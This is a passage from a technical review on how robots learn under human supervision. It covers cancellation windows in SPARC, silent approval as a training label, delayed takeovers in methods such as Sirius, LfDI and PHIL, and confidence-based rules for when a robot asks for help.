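SPARC was originally meant for therapy, and DREAM, a European project on robot-assisted therapy for children with autism, helped to fund the tutoring study. Like the teacher in that study, a therapist has to watch a child and a robot at the same time, and in both settings the robot's mistakes affect the child directly.

Designers should still be careful about applying the classroom results to therapy. In the food-web game, the child set the pace and could start another move at any moment. In a therapy exercise where the child and the robot take turns, the robot can propose its next action during the natural pause between turns, so a window of several seconds might fit without delaying anything. Feedback on the child's response is harder. If the exercise depends on the child connecting the response with the robot's reaction, even a short wait could weaken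 that connection, but a wrong reaction could reinforce the wrong response.

Katie Winkle and colleagues (2020) used the same approach in a gym, where a robot coach learned from a fitness instructor. *LEADOR* (Winkle and Senft, 2021) then set out a general method for designing social robots with experts such as teachers and trainers. The expert first helps decide which situations the robot should recognise and which actions it should be able to take. She then teaches the robot on site, during real interactions, instead of engineers programming its behaviour in advance or having a person control it remotely.

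Coaching probably allows longer windows than the children's game for some actions but not others. Encouragement during a long run may stay fitting for half a minute, so waiting a few seconds would hardly matter. Posture corrections and instructions to slow down may be needed at once. An instructor would know these differences better than an engineer, and the first stage of the method is a good time to ask her how long each action stays useful and how soon the robot may repeat it.

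Therapy and coaching sessions could provide the missing comparison of window lengths without a separate experiment if the robot varied its window slightly from session to session. The log would have to include the time between proposals, since a teacher who has three seconds between them may use the same window very differently from one who has thirty.

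## What a missed cancellation teaches the robot

A SPARC robot treats any action the supervisor doesn't cancel as approved, so after a missed cancellation it also stores the mistake as a good example. Unless somebody removes that example, the robot can repeat the mistake with the next child.

### Silence as a reward

In the simulated kitchen, Senft and colleagues gave a reward of 0.25 to every proposed action the teacher did not stop. If she chose a different action, her choice earned 0.5 and the rejected proposal earned nothing. The robot kept a value for each action in each situation and always proposed the one with the highest value.

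Under these rules, the effect of a missed cancellation tends to persist. In a new situation, every action has a value of zero. If the teacher doesn't cancel a wrong action in time, that action then has the highest value, so the robot will propose it again next time. Rejecting it then doesn't lower its value, so the teacher has to raise another action's value above it. If the robot adjusts its values in small steps, choosing the right action once offsets about two missed cancellations.

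The tutoring robot learned from refusals, which it stored with a score of −1. It gave a score of +1 to actions the teacher had selected or accepted, so an action she didn't cancel had as much weight as one she had chosen herself.

Learning from silence is useful because it labels every action without any work from the teacher. Most people who tried to teach the kitchen robot by scoring its actions failed, and Senft and colleagues attribute this largely to teachers not rewarding correct actions consistently. Ignoring silence would avoid some false labels but lose many correct ones.

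### How many approvals are false

Let *p* be the share of proposals that are wrong and *F* the share of those that the supervisor cancels in time. If she leaves all the right proposals alone, the share of passively approved actions that are wrong is

*p*(1 − *F*) / (*p*(1 − *F*) + 1 − *p*)

| Proposals that are wrong | False approvals if she cancels half of them | False approvals if she cancels 80% |
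|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 30% | 18% | 8% |
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.4% |

False approvals are most common early in training, when the robot has few correct examples to outweigh them. Early mistakes may therefore warrant stronger safeguards than their immediate harm alone would justify.

The cost model can include this effect. If the robot keeps proposing the same wrong action until the teacher cancels it once, then after the first miss the action gets through another (1 − *F*)/*F* times on average. That is 0.25 times if she cancels 80% of wrong proposals, once if she cancels half, and four times if she cancels a fifth. The loss from a missed cancellation is then *L*/*F* instead of *L*.

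The worked example, in which a window was barely worthwhile, left out this effect. With no window, *F* is zero, and the robot would repeat the error indefinitely unless the teacher could correct it some other way. This makes a window more valuable while the robot is still learning. However, the formula assumes that each repetition gives the teacher a fresh chance to catch the error. If she let the action through because she thought it was right, she will probably do so again.

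One remedy is to give silence less weight. If right actions should score +1 and wrong ones −1, and a share *w* of silent approvals is false, then a silent approval should score 1 − 2*w* on average. When 30% of proposals are wrong, this comes to 0.84 if the supervisor cancels 80% of the wrong ones and 0.65 if she cancels half. The kitchen robot counts silence half as much as a correction, which by this formula would suit a teacher whose silent approvals were false a quarter of the time. The designer could estimate *F* by having the robot propose some plainly wrong actions as a test.

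Giving all silence the same weight is still crude. *MILE* (2025) models a person's decision to take over from a robot as depending on the effort of intervening, how bad the outcome could be and what the person expects the robot to do. People are more likely to step in when the robot might break a glass jar than when a mistake would do little damage, so silence is stronger evidence of approval when the stakes are high. A supervisor may let a clumsy but harmless action pass because stopping it isn't worth the trouble, and the robot will record the action as approved.

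In the model, the person has to decide before seeing the robot's action, so she has to predict it. Announcing the action removes some of this uncertainty because the supervisor can read the proposal, although the effort and the stakes still affect whether she responds.

### Refusals made in haste

A hurried supervisor, as the tutoring robot's teacher sometimes was, makes the opposite error by cancelling right actions, which the robot then records as wrong. If she cancels a share *u* of the right proposals, the share of her refusals that are false is

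(1 − *p*)*u* / ((1 − *p*)*u* + *pF*)

Suppose a supervisor cancels 80% of the robot's wrong proposals and 20% of its right ones. When 30% of proposals are wrong, 37% of her refusals are false, meaning that they cancel a right proposal. When the robot improves and only 10% of proposals are wrong, 69% of her refusals are false. So if her habits stay the same, better proposals reduce false approvals but raise the share of refusals that are false. If she cancels everything, that share equals the share of proposals that were right.

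False refusals can also be harder to correct, because the robot may never propose a wrongly refused action again. The teacher then has to notice that the action is missing and select it herself, whereas a wrongly approved action comes back as another proposal that she can cancel. This may be one reason the teacher in the classroom study selected about as many actions in the later sessions as in the earlier ones.

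The kitchen robot's rule avoided this problem because rejecting a proposal lost nothing, but the robot could not learn from a refusal alone that an action was wrong. A tablet could have separate "wrong" and "skip" buttons, with the robot storing an example only when the teacher presses "wrong". A hurried teacher would still have to choose between them, so "skip" should be larger.

### Feedback that arrives late

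Other robots learn from rewards and punishments that a trainer gives while they are moving. The robot may take several more actions before she presses a button, so the learning algorithm has to work out which action she was judging.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, divides each reward among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was responding to each. One common setting treats all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds as equally likely. With that setting, if the robot acts every 0.2 seconds, TAMER splits the reward equally among three actions. Deep TAMER, a 2018 version for neural networks, allowed for delays of up to four seconds.

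The COACH algorithm, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and they set the delay to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The algorithm also gave some credit to the actions before that one, with less for older actions.

In the published log, the tutoring robot's teacher took a median of 1.2 seconds to refuse a proposal, which is longer than most of these delays. A trainer following a movement can see it going wrong and prepare to respond, whereas a proposal appears all at once. Designers therefore shouldn't base the length of a cancellation window on the settings of TAMER or COACH.

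When the robot shows each proposed action on a screen, it is usually clear which action the supervisor is refusing. It is less clear when the supervisor presses cancel just after a new proposal has replaced the old one. A refusal 0.3 seconds after a proposal appears, for example, is almost certainly too quick to be a judgement of that proposal, so the robot should apply it to the previous proposal or discard it.

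### The seconds before a takeover

Much recent work trains robot arms from takeovers, in which a person watches the robot and seizes control when something goes wrong. The basic method, HG-DAgger, trains the robot to imitate what people do after taking over. The robot's own actions are also available as training data, but the ones just before a takeover are suspect because something was already going wrong and the person had not yet reacted.

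Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, dealt with this by discarding the last 15 robot actions before each takeover, because their operator took about as long to react as those actions lasted, roughly two seconds. Their system, Sirius, also gave the takeovers more weight, so that they counted for half of the training data. The original human demonstrations kept their share of the dataset, and the robot's remaining actions made up the rest.

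Suppose a dataset consists of 10% demonstrations, 10% takeovers, 5% robot actions from just before a takeover and 75% other robot actions. Reweighting changes these shares to 10%, 50%, zero and 40%, so each takeover action counts about nine times as much as an unchallenged robot action. Sirius therefore also learns from robot actions that the supervisor didn't interrupt, but it gives them much less weight than a person's own actions, and it gives no weight to robot actions in the two seconds before a takeover.

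Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. After three rounds of training, it improved success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robots. In the simulated tasks, performance fell when the researchers treated the suspect actions as ordinary robot data.

That comparison supports discarding some actions before a takeover, but it doesn't show that two seconds is the right amount, because the alternative was to discard none. Each task also had only one operator. The same two-second cutoff would leave bad actions in the data if the operator reacted more slowly, and would remove good ones if the operator reacted faster.

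In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on three equally large sets of takeovers that differed in delay. A simulated expert did the supervising, so the researchers could control the delay precisely. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. The robot's runs ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

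A robot might veer off its path towards a tree. If its supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid hitting trees, but it may not learn to stay on the path.

Zhu and colleagues had people supervise simulated cars. After each takeover, the supervisor rated how late it was on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or could no longer be prevented. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that a stretch of driving that led to a takeover was worse than one that did not, provided that the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the stretch that led to the takeover. It uses many such comparisons to estimate which actions were to blame.

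On a simulated motorway, cars trained this way drove 928 units on average and crashed or otherwise failed in 34% of runs, compared with 510 units and 85% for cars trained with HG-DAgger. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' ratings with rough guesses, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%, so asking people how late they were seems useful.

The same experiments included Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a method close to passive approval. It treats actions shortly before a takeover as bad and other unchallenged actions as good. On the motorway, it failed in every run, after an average of only 130 units. Zhu and colleagues blame its assumption that all is well if nobody intervenes, which is false when takeovers are delayed. Treating every action in the 30 steps before a takeover as bad did not solve the problem, because some of those actions were fine.

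At a simulated roundabout, however, EIL completed the task as often as HG-DAgger, in 61% of runs, and failed less often, in 30% of runs compared with 36%. Silence can evidently be a useful label in one task and a harmful one in another, even with the same learning method.

### Judging the plan instead of the movement

Two newer methods show the supervisor what the robot is about to do, so she can take over before it makes an error. This makes them closer to a cancellation window, although the robot does not wait for her.

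In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a display shows where a simulated car will be over the next second and updates every second. If the person takes over, the algorithm records that her action was better than the car's and assumes it would also be better at the next few forecast positions. This extends her correction forward in time, whereas Sirius revises the record of what happened before the takeover.

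In the driving task, success rose as the researchers extended the correction from two forecast steps to four (about 0.4 seconds), and fell when they extended it much further. The car learns little about the danger ahead if the correction covers too few steps, but with too many it applies the correction in places where the person would have done something else. The researchers also prove a bound on the car's performance that includes both sources of error.

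With a human supervisor and 10,000 steps of training, the car reached its destination in 76% of tests. The best competing method with the same amount of training succeeded in 46%, and EIL in 1%. However, the competing methods differed in how they learned as well as in what they did with the forecast.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to real robot arms in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. Their system, PHIL, uses a headset to show the operator the next 1.5 seconds of planned movement as a coloured path in the room. The robot replans every half second and carries out only the first third of each plan. The operator can inspect the rest of the plan while the robot carries out the first part, so the preview adds no delay.

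After the operator takes over, the robot keeps making and displaying plans. PHIL treats each of these plans as rejected, pairs it with what the arm did over the following 1.5 seconds, and trains the robot to prefer what the arm did. It treats the last plan on display when the operator lets go as accepted. PHIL does not treat the seconds before the takeover as bad data, and it usually does not use the plan that prompted the operator to step in.

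This approach has a similar silence problem, because it counts continuing to hold the control as a rejection. If the operator takes 1.2 seconds to notice that the robot's plans have become acceptable, the headset will show two or three good plans in that time. PHIL excludes only the last of them, so it records the other one or two as bad.

Jiang and colleagues compared corrections made with and without the preview, and also tested a mixture of the two. These are the average success rates over four tasks, with 25 trials of each task:

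| Training method | Without preview | With preview | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preferring corrections to rejected plans | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Showing the supervisor the plan in advance helped a lot when the robot also learned from the rejected plans, but hardly at all when it only imitated the corrections. Imitating a mixture of corrections did almost as well as the full method (52% versus 54%), and with 100 trials behind each figure, that difference could easily be chance. Late corrections may have helped in the mixture because they showed the robot how to recover from errors.

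The 12% result shows that learning from rejected plans worked worse with a mixture of early cancellations and late interventions than with either kind of correction alone. The early and late corrections may have taught the robot conflicting preferences. A robot with a cancellation window will usually produce both kinds of data, since supervisors also interrupt actions that they failed to cancel. Its designer should label them separately and check that training on both together helps.

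### What applies to announced proposals

Discarding the seconds before an intervention makes sense when the supervisor interrupts an action after its cancellation window has closed. The robot should then withdraw the approval it has just recorded. Discarding them makes little sense when she refuses a proposal, because the robot has not yet done anything wrong and the previous two seconds may contain a good action that she deliberately let pass.

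When actions depend on each other, a later objection may also cast doubt on an earlier approval. If a kitchen robot picks up the wrong object and the teacher doesn't notice, the teacher may object only when the robot proposes putting that object in the oven. The robot could then give less weight to the teacher's apparent approval of picking it up.

LfDI relies on people to report how late they were, but a robot that announces its actions can measure the delay from its log. If the supervisor can still take back an action for a few seconds after the window closes, a late press corrects the label without adding any delay.

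With the response times from the worked example and 30% of proposals wrong, a window of 1.64 seconds makes 8.5% of approvals false. If the robot accepts late refusals as label corrections for another two seconds, this drops to about 0.1%. If the supervisor watches only 80% of the time, the same extension reduces false approvals from 14% to 8%, because she can't refuse proposals she never sees. A designer who wants cleaner training data should therefore try extending the period for correcting labels before lengthening the cancellation window.

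The robot also has to store each label with the situation in which it proposed the action. Otherwise the delay can grow. Suppose praise is right immediately after a feeding, and the robot waits two seconds before giving it. If the robot stores the situation at the moment it speaks, it learns to propose praise two seconds after a feeding. It then waits another two seconds, so the praise comes four seconds late.

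When the teacher selects an action herself, the robot has to allow for her response time, as TAMER and COACH do. She is responding to what she saw a second or so earlier, and the game may have changed before she presses the button.

Extending a correction forward in time suits a car on a collision course better than a tutoring robot. Congratulating a child may be wrong now but right three seconds later, once she has finished her move. But learning from pairs of actions should work well when a robot proposes actions to a teacher. When the teacher replaces "congratulate" with "move the mouse towards the wheat", she shows which of the two actions she prefers in that situation. Senft and colleagues had the tutoring robot learn only from her choice. If it had stored both actions as a pair, it would have learned more without any extra work for her.

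## Setting the window by type of action and by the robot's confidence

The SPARC robots did not adjust the cancellation window to the action or to their confidence in it. Senft's thesis suggests varying the window by type of action, varying it by the robot's confidence, or letting the teacher set it, but his studies tested none of these. A designer can build the first two into the software as rules, and the cost model gives some idea of how well they would work.

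The type of action determines how much harm a mistake does (*L*) and how much each second of delay costs (*c*). Confidence is the robot's own estimate of the probability that its proposal is right, or 1 − *p*. With the response times from the worked example, a window is better than immediate execution only if

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*L* / *c*) > 2.1 seconds

The left side is the odds that the proposal is wrong, multiplied by the number of seconds of delay that would be as bad as a wrong action. The limit of 2.1 seconds is the lowest possible value of *W*/*F*(*W*), the length of the window divided by the share of wrong actions it stops. In the base case the left side is 2.2 seconds, which is why the window was barely worthwhile.

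### Urgency and harm

Senft suggests a short window for urgent actions and a long or infinite one for actions that could do harm but can wait. The table applies the cost model to four kinds of action, using invented ratios and assuming that one proposal in ten is wrong.

| Kind of action | Example | *L*/*c* | Best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, little harm if wrong | Praise for a move | 10 s | None |
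| Unhurried, little harm if wrong | Reminder of the rules | 50 s | 2.1 s |
| Unhurried, serious harm if wrong | Pouring hot water | 1,000 s | 3.4 s |
| Urgent, serious harm if wrong | Emergency braking | 20 s | 1.6 s |

The model leads to a different conclusion from Senft's about urgent actions. Unless the action expires first, the best window is either zero or at least 1.6 seconds, because a shorter nonzero window delays the action without giving the supervisor enough time to stop it. An urgent action that does little harm should therefore usually start at once.

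For unhurried actions, raising *L*/*c* from 20 to 1,000 seconds only about doubles the best window, because an attentive supervisor responds within 3.4 seconds in more than 99% of cases. A much longer window would help only if she looked away and then looked back, and no finite window stops the errors she never sees. This is a good reason to require explicit approval for pouring hot water, since little is lost if the water arrives late.

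The designer also has to decide what happens when nobody responds. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics*, discuss robots in orbit, where an answer from the ground may arrive after the deadline for acting. They conclude that the design must specify who can approve and cancel actions, and what the robot may do by itself if help comes too late. A tutoring robot that gets no response from its supervisor might give the reminder but drop the praise.

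### Emergency braking

Emergency braking has the same ratio of harm to delay as the base case, so the best window is also the same. If *L* and *c* are both five times as large, the loss is too, and the window still reduces it by less than 5%.

Senft and colleagues chose this example because neither waiting nor acting is safe. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second and needs about 12 metres to stop when braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared. It can therefore wait at most two seconds before braking if an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, and 0.6 seconds if the obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. Drivers in the takeover studies needed 2.7 seconds on average, so most would be too late to veto the braking in either case.

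If the driver can't respond in time, the car has to decide whether to brake without her. If hitting a real obstacle would be ten times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance that the obstacle is real exceeds one in eleven. It should brake immediately, because a cancellation window would only delay the stop.

The car could also begin with a milder action, sounding an alert and braking gently at 3 metres per second squared for one second, then braking hard unless the driver objects. It would stop in about 20 metres, compared with 26 if it had kept its speed during that second. If the driver objects, the car has lost only 11 km/h. One second is too short for most drivers to object, so the main benefit is that gentle braking reduces the harm from either error.

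### Actions that can be undone

A mistake does less harm if the robot can undo it. When one proposal in ten is wrong, no window is worthwhile unless a wrong action is at least as bad as about 19 seconds of delay. If the tutoring robot moves an animal to the wrong place on the touchscreen, it can correct the move in three or four seconds, so moving an animal probably needs no window. The robot would still have to remove the mistake from its training examples.

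Many actions become irreversible only partway through. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) describes a robot that, when about to pick up a wine glass, can hold its gripper above the stem and look again before deciding whether to go on. Such a robot could announce its action, start reaching at once, and let the cancellation window run until just before contact. If the reach takes two seconds, the supervisor has two seconds to watch where the gripper is going and object, and the window adds no delay.

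This works only if the robot can safely stop at that point. A gripper can hover above a glass, but a walking robot can't stop halfway through a step.

### Measuring how long an action stays useful

A designer needs to know actions' validity windows to sort them by urgency. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (Zhan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure these windows in simulation. Its benchmark, AWAIT, has 18 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as switching off the heat before milk boils over. The validity window opens at the first moment when the action can succeed. The researchers find its end by letting the simulation continue from that moment without the robot and recording when success becomes impossible.

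| How the validity window opens | Example | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| The robot opens it by its own action | Applying glue to a handle | 21.8 s |
| Visible signs announce it | Milk heating up | 18.1 s |
| It opens without warning | A cup falling | 2.2 s |

In the first two groups, the robot can propose its next action before the validity window opens, so giving the supervisor time to cancel need not delay the action. In the third group it can't, and a cancellation window of 1.6 seconds would use about three quarters of the average time available. The shortest task, catching a falling ruler, allows 0.255 seconds, only slightly longer than people need to press a button when a light flashes.

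The benchmark also shows that success falls quickly as delay grows. The researchers tested robots controlled by vision-language models (AI models that interpret images and text) and added a fixed delay to each decision. When that delay was less than 6% of the validity window, the systems' average scores ranged from 36% to 63%, and when it was 20% or more, from 2% to 22%. A cancellation window before every decision would have a similar effect. One wait of 1.6 seconds takes up less than a tenth of a 20-second validity window, but five of them take up 40%. A designer therefore has to count how many times the robot will stop for a veto during a task.

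These robots were also slow, with the four control methods averaging between 12 and 131 seconds per decision when all used the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. None of the robots completed a task when the simulation ran in real time, while people operating the arms by remote control scored 85%. At these speeds, the validity window may close before the supervisor sees a proposal.

If a robot is told how much time is left, it can decide whether it has time to wait. In one trial, each decision took 5 seconds and the researchers told the robot that the milk would boil over in 7.1 seconds. It switched off the heat immediately and succeeded. Looking again first would have taken 10 seconds, because it required two decisions. A supervised robot could use the same information to skip the cancellation window if a mistake would do little harm and waiting would make the action useless.

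### More time for doubtful proposals

Senft's other proposal is to give the supervisor more time when the robot is unsure. In the cost model this means changing *p* and leaving everything else at its base value:

| Chance that the proposal is wrong | Best window |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 9% | None |
| 10% | 1.6 s |
| 20% | 2.0 s |
| 30% | 2.3 s |
| 50% | 2.7 s |

As the robot becomes more confident, the best window shortens from 2.7 seconds to 1.6, then drops straight to zero when the chance of an error falls below 9.5%. Close to that threshold, small fluctuations in confidence would switch the window on and off. This would make the robot's timing hard for a supervisor to predict, though it would hardly affect the expected loss, because having a window and having none are about equally good there.

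The chance of error above which a window is worthwhile depends on the type of action. If a wrong action is as bad as 100 seconds of delay instead of 20, the threshold is 2%. If it is only as bad as 5 seconds, the threshold is about 30%. A robot that applies one confidence threshold to every action will delay too many harmless actions or too few harmful ones.

For very doubtful proposals, explicit approval is usually better than a longer window. When half the proposals are wrong, the best window gives a loss of 1.56 per proposal, while waiting for approval gives 0.65 plus the effort of confirming. The window is better only if confirming a proposal is as much of a burden as 1.8 seconds of delay. A robot that is nearly always right should act at once. In many settings, the model therefore supports having the robot act when it is confident and ask when it is not.

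### Acting or asking

Chernova (2009), in *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, describes a robot that follows this rule. She developed the method, confidence-based autonomy, with Manuela Veloso. Each time the robot finishes an action, it makes two checks before choosing the next:

1. It compares the current situation with the examples it has learned from. If the nearest example is more than three times as far away as examples usually are from each other, the situation is unfamiliar.
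2. It checks how confident it is in its preferred action. The threshold is the average confidence of the mistakes it made on test examples, and it can differ from one pair of actions to another.

If the situation is familiar and the robot's confidence is high enough, it acts immediately. Otherwise it stops and asks the teacher what to do. It keeps observing while it waits, and if the situation changes into one it knows, it continues without an answer. A robot with a cancellation window could likewise drop a proposal that no longer fits the situation.

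The teacher can also correct an action that the robot has begun by itself. The robot lets the action finish, because interrupting it might leave the robot unstable or unsafe, but it learns what it should have done.

Chernova compared several versions of the method in a driving simulator. The robot's car travelled at 60 miles an hour past slower traffic and could stay in its lane or move left or right. The last column gives the share of time that the trained car spent in contact with another car:

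| Teaching method | Demonstrations | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose what to demonstrate | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot asked, using one threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot asked, using several thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher only corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Robot asked and teacher corrected | 703 | 0% |

Using several thresholds halved the number of demonstrations. But a robot that only asked never learned to avoid all collisions, because it did not ask when it was confident but wrong. The teacher's corrections removed these mistakes. The robot that asked still had fewer collisions during training than the one that relied on corrections alone (188 versus 278).

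The simulator in this experiment paused whenever the robot asked for help, so waiting did no harm. A real car could not pause like this. The experiment also suggests that a teacher needs time to correct confident actions. The simulator normally ran at five steps a second, but Chernova slowed it to two in the version that relied on corrections alone, so that the teacher could make them accurately.

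*Efficient behavior learning in human–robot collaboration* (Munzer, Toussaint and Lopes, 2017) describes a similar rule for a robot that helps a person assemble a toolbox. If the estimated risk of its next action is below a threshold, the robot starts at once. Otherwise it asks whether the action is right.

The robot trains 50 models, each on a random 40% of its examples, and each model rates the available actions. The "risk" of the chosen action is the average amount by which these ratings would have to change for that action to be rated highest. An action that all 50 models rate highest has a low risk even if it could injure someone. The method therefore sorts actions by confidence, and a designer would need a separate estimate of harm.

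The person can object after a low-risk action has started, and the robot then learns what it should have done. If the person says nothing until the action ends, the robot counts the action as correct. The person therefore has until the action ends to correct the robot's training data. The paper does not describe any way to stop the action partway, so this window doesn't protect anyone from the mistake.

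In simulation, a lower threshold produced more questions and fewer errors. With a threshold of 0.0005, the robot needed 56 instructions over 20 assemblies, compared with 115 for a robot that first learned from ten complete demonstrations. It made only 0.3 more errors on average. When a random 20% of instructions were wrong, the robot made three to four times as many mistakes. On a real Baxter robot with a low threshold, the person had to change 22 of the robot's suggestions in the first assembly, six in the second and four in the third. The robot made no errors on its own, but the demonstration included only three assemblies.

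The risk estimate was less reliable for the toolbox task than for stacking blocks, which was simpler. Right and wrong decisions often had similar risk scores, so the robot made some errors even with a very low threshold.

### A robot that is confidently wrong

A rule based on confidence gives the supervisor the least time to stop errors the robot is sure about. This can get worse if the robot treats silence as approval. When Munzer and colleagues' robot recognises a situation from its stored examples, it sets the risk of the stored action to zero. If the person overlooks a mistake once, the robot stores it as correct and starts the same action without asking the next time. A SPARC robot with confidence-based windows could have the same problem, because each missed cancellation would raise its confidence and shorten the next window.

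The rule therefore depends on calibration, the match between the robot's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a robot is well calibrated, 80% of the proposals it makes with 80% confidence are right.

Zollo and Zemel tested the calibration of four vision-language-action models in 22 combinations of model and simulated task set, with 500 trials in each. These models choose each part of a movement from a list of options and give every option a probability. The researchers took the average probability of the chosen options as the robot's confidence and compared it with how often the robot completed the task.

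They then tracked the confidence of one of the models, OpenVLA, throughout each task. Its calibration was poor before the first movement, improved sharply until about halfway through, and later levelled off or got worse. After an irreversible failure, its confidence in the next movement could still be very high even though the robot could no longer complete the task.

A robot announces its action before it starts moving, when its confidence is least reliable, which is a problem for a cancellation window based on confidence. This is a reason to let the robot begin with a reversible movement and decide how much time the supervisor needs once it has a better view. In one trial, the robot's confidence fell well before its gripper reached a wine bottle, which it then knocked over. A rule that stopped the robot when its confidence was unusually low and it was close to an object might have prevented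 this, but would also have stopped some successful attempts.

Two simple corrections helped. In the first, the researchers reworded the instruction 20 times and averaged the robot's confidence over all the versions. This reduced the calibration error of OpenVLA by up to about 40%. The second adapts Platt scaling, which uses a set of past trials to fit a curve from the stated confidence *c* to a more accurate one:

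*g*(*c*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*αc* + *β*)))

The researchers fitted *α* and *β* separately for each part of the movement, because a robot may be overconfident about turning its wrist but not about closing its gripper.

A single curve of this kind corrects the confidence scores but normally leaves their order unchanged, so it can't separate right proposals from wrong ones if their scores are similar. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) measured how well OpenVLA's confidence separates success from failure, using the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a lower confidence than a randomly chosen success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On 100 simulated test cases, the original model scored 0.45. After Godwin trained it to be more confident in successful attempts than in failed ones, it scored 0.73.

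The training also reduced the robot's success rate from 58% to 55%, though a drop that small may be due to chance. A small add-on that read the original model's internal activity scored 0.64, within the margin of error of the trained model's score, and left the robot's behaviour unchanged. All these scores were measured well into the task, so confidence at the moment of a proposal may be less informative.

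The cost model gives an idea of what this means for cancellation windows. Suppose that one proposal in ten is wrong, and that the robot executes confident proposals at once and gives doubtful ones a window of two to two and a half seconds. The table compares three qualities of confidence with a fixed window and with none:

| Rule | Wrong actions carried out, per 100 proposals | Average delay per proposal | Total loss |
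|---|---|---|---|
| No window | 10.0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Fixed window of 1.64 s | 2.2 | 1.48 s | 1.91 |
| Very informative confidence | 1.9 | 0.29 s | 0.67 |
| Separation of 0.74 | 5.1 | 0.38 s | 1.41 |
| Confidence no better than chance | 8.1 | 0.46 s | 2.07 |

In the "very informative" row, the robot is confident in 80% of its proposals. Of those, 2% are wrong, compared with 42% of the rest. The row for 0.74 is based on the assumption that the confidence scores of right and wrong proposals follow two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a threshold that delays a fifth of the right proposals also delays about half of the wrong ones.

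With good confidence estimates, this rule has about a third of the loss of a fixed window. Even a separation of 0.74 reduces the total loss by a quarter, but the reduction comes from saving time. The robot carries out more than twice as many wrong actions as with the fixed window, which would be unacceptable if those actions could hurt someone. If confidence is no better than chance, the rule is worse than having no window. Even in the best case, the robot is confident about more than four fifths of the wrong actions it carries out.

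### Deciding when to ask

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a known error rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes its use in KnowNo, a planning method that Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023. The robot forms a set of actions that might be right. It acts if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several.

To decide which actions belong in the set, the designer first collects situations in which the right action is known. Suppose there are 99 situations and the set should contain the right action at least 90% of the time. For each situation, the designer subtracts the probability the robot gave to the right action from one, then takes the 90th smallest of these scores. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every action with a probability of at least 0.2. A robot that gives "congratulate" 0.7 and "encourage"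 0.25 would ask, because both actions are in the set. If it gave "congratulate" 0.9, it would act, because no other action could reach 0.2.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all situations, so the robot may be right less often than that when it acts alone. If it acts alone in half the situations and makes all its errors there, it could be wrong 20% of the time in that half. A designer should therefore measure the error rate of the confident proposals separately.

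A failure detector's guarantee can also fail to cover what a supervisor needs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) limits how often its failure detector raises a false alarm during a successful run. If such a detector triggered the cancellation window, the guarantee would limit unnecessary waiting but not how many failures the detector misses.

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) use conformal prediction to choose between kinds of help. Their robot generates several possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model then judges which outcomes match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option. If one movement remains, the robot makes it. If several remain, it asks a question, such as whether the person meant the left or right side. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements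 and learns from the correction. In ambiguous cases, this did 30% better than earlier methods that relied on the model's uncalibrated judgement.

In those ambiguous cases, asking the person would help more than a longer cancellation window. If the robot doesn't know which side the person meant, it can get the answer by asking, but it would learn from a veto only that its first guess was wrong.

A robot with low confidence may also gain nothing from help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trained an exploring robot to decide when to alert its supervisor and compared it with robots that used thresholds and other rules. In offline simulations, the trained robot explored more ground and made more progress per alert than the others. Robots that received help explored 7.7 square metres more than robots in closely matched situations that continued alone. A supervised robot could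 similarly estimate whether help would be useful, to avoid interrupting a person who can't improve on its choice.

All these methods work less well when the robot's surroundings differ from those in the calibration data. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) lists calibration in unfamiliar settings as one of the main unsolved problems, partly because researchers rarely have access to the data large models were trained on, so they can't easily tell what counts as unfamiliar.

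In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with an existing failure detector that uses a conformal threshold. They tested it with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions, and tried to improve it by adding similar changes to its training and calibration data. They scored it by F1, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are right. On a real robot arm, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one control model and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another. An alarm that sounded on every run would have scored 0.73 for the first model, well above the improved detector, and 0.77 for the second.

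*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, also warns that the results of such methods depend heavily on calibration and the choice of threshold. A designer should therefore test the threshold where the robot will work and retest it when the task or surroundings change.

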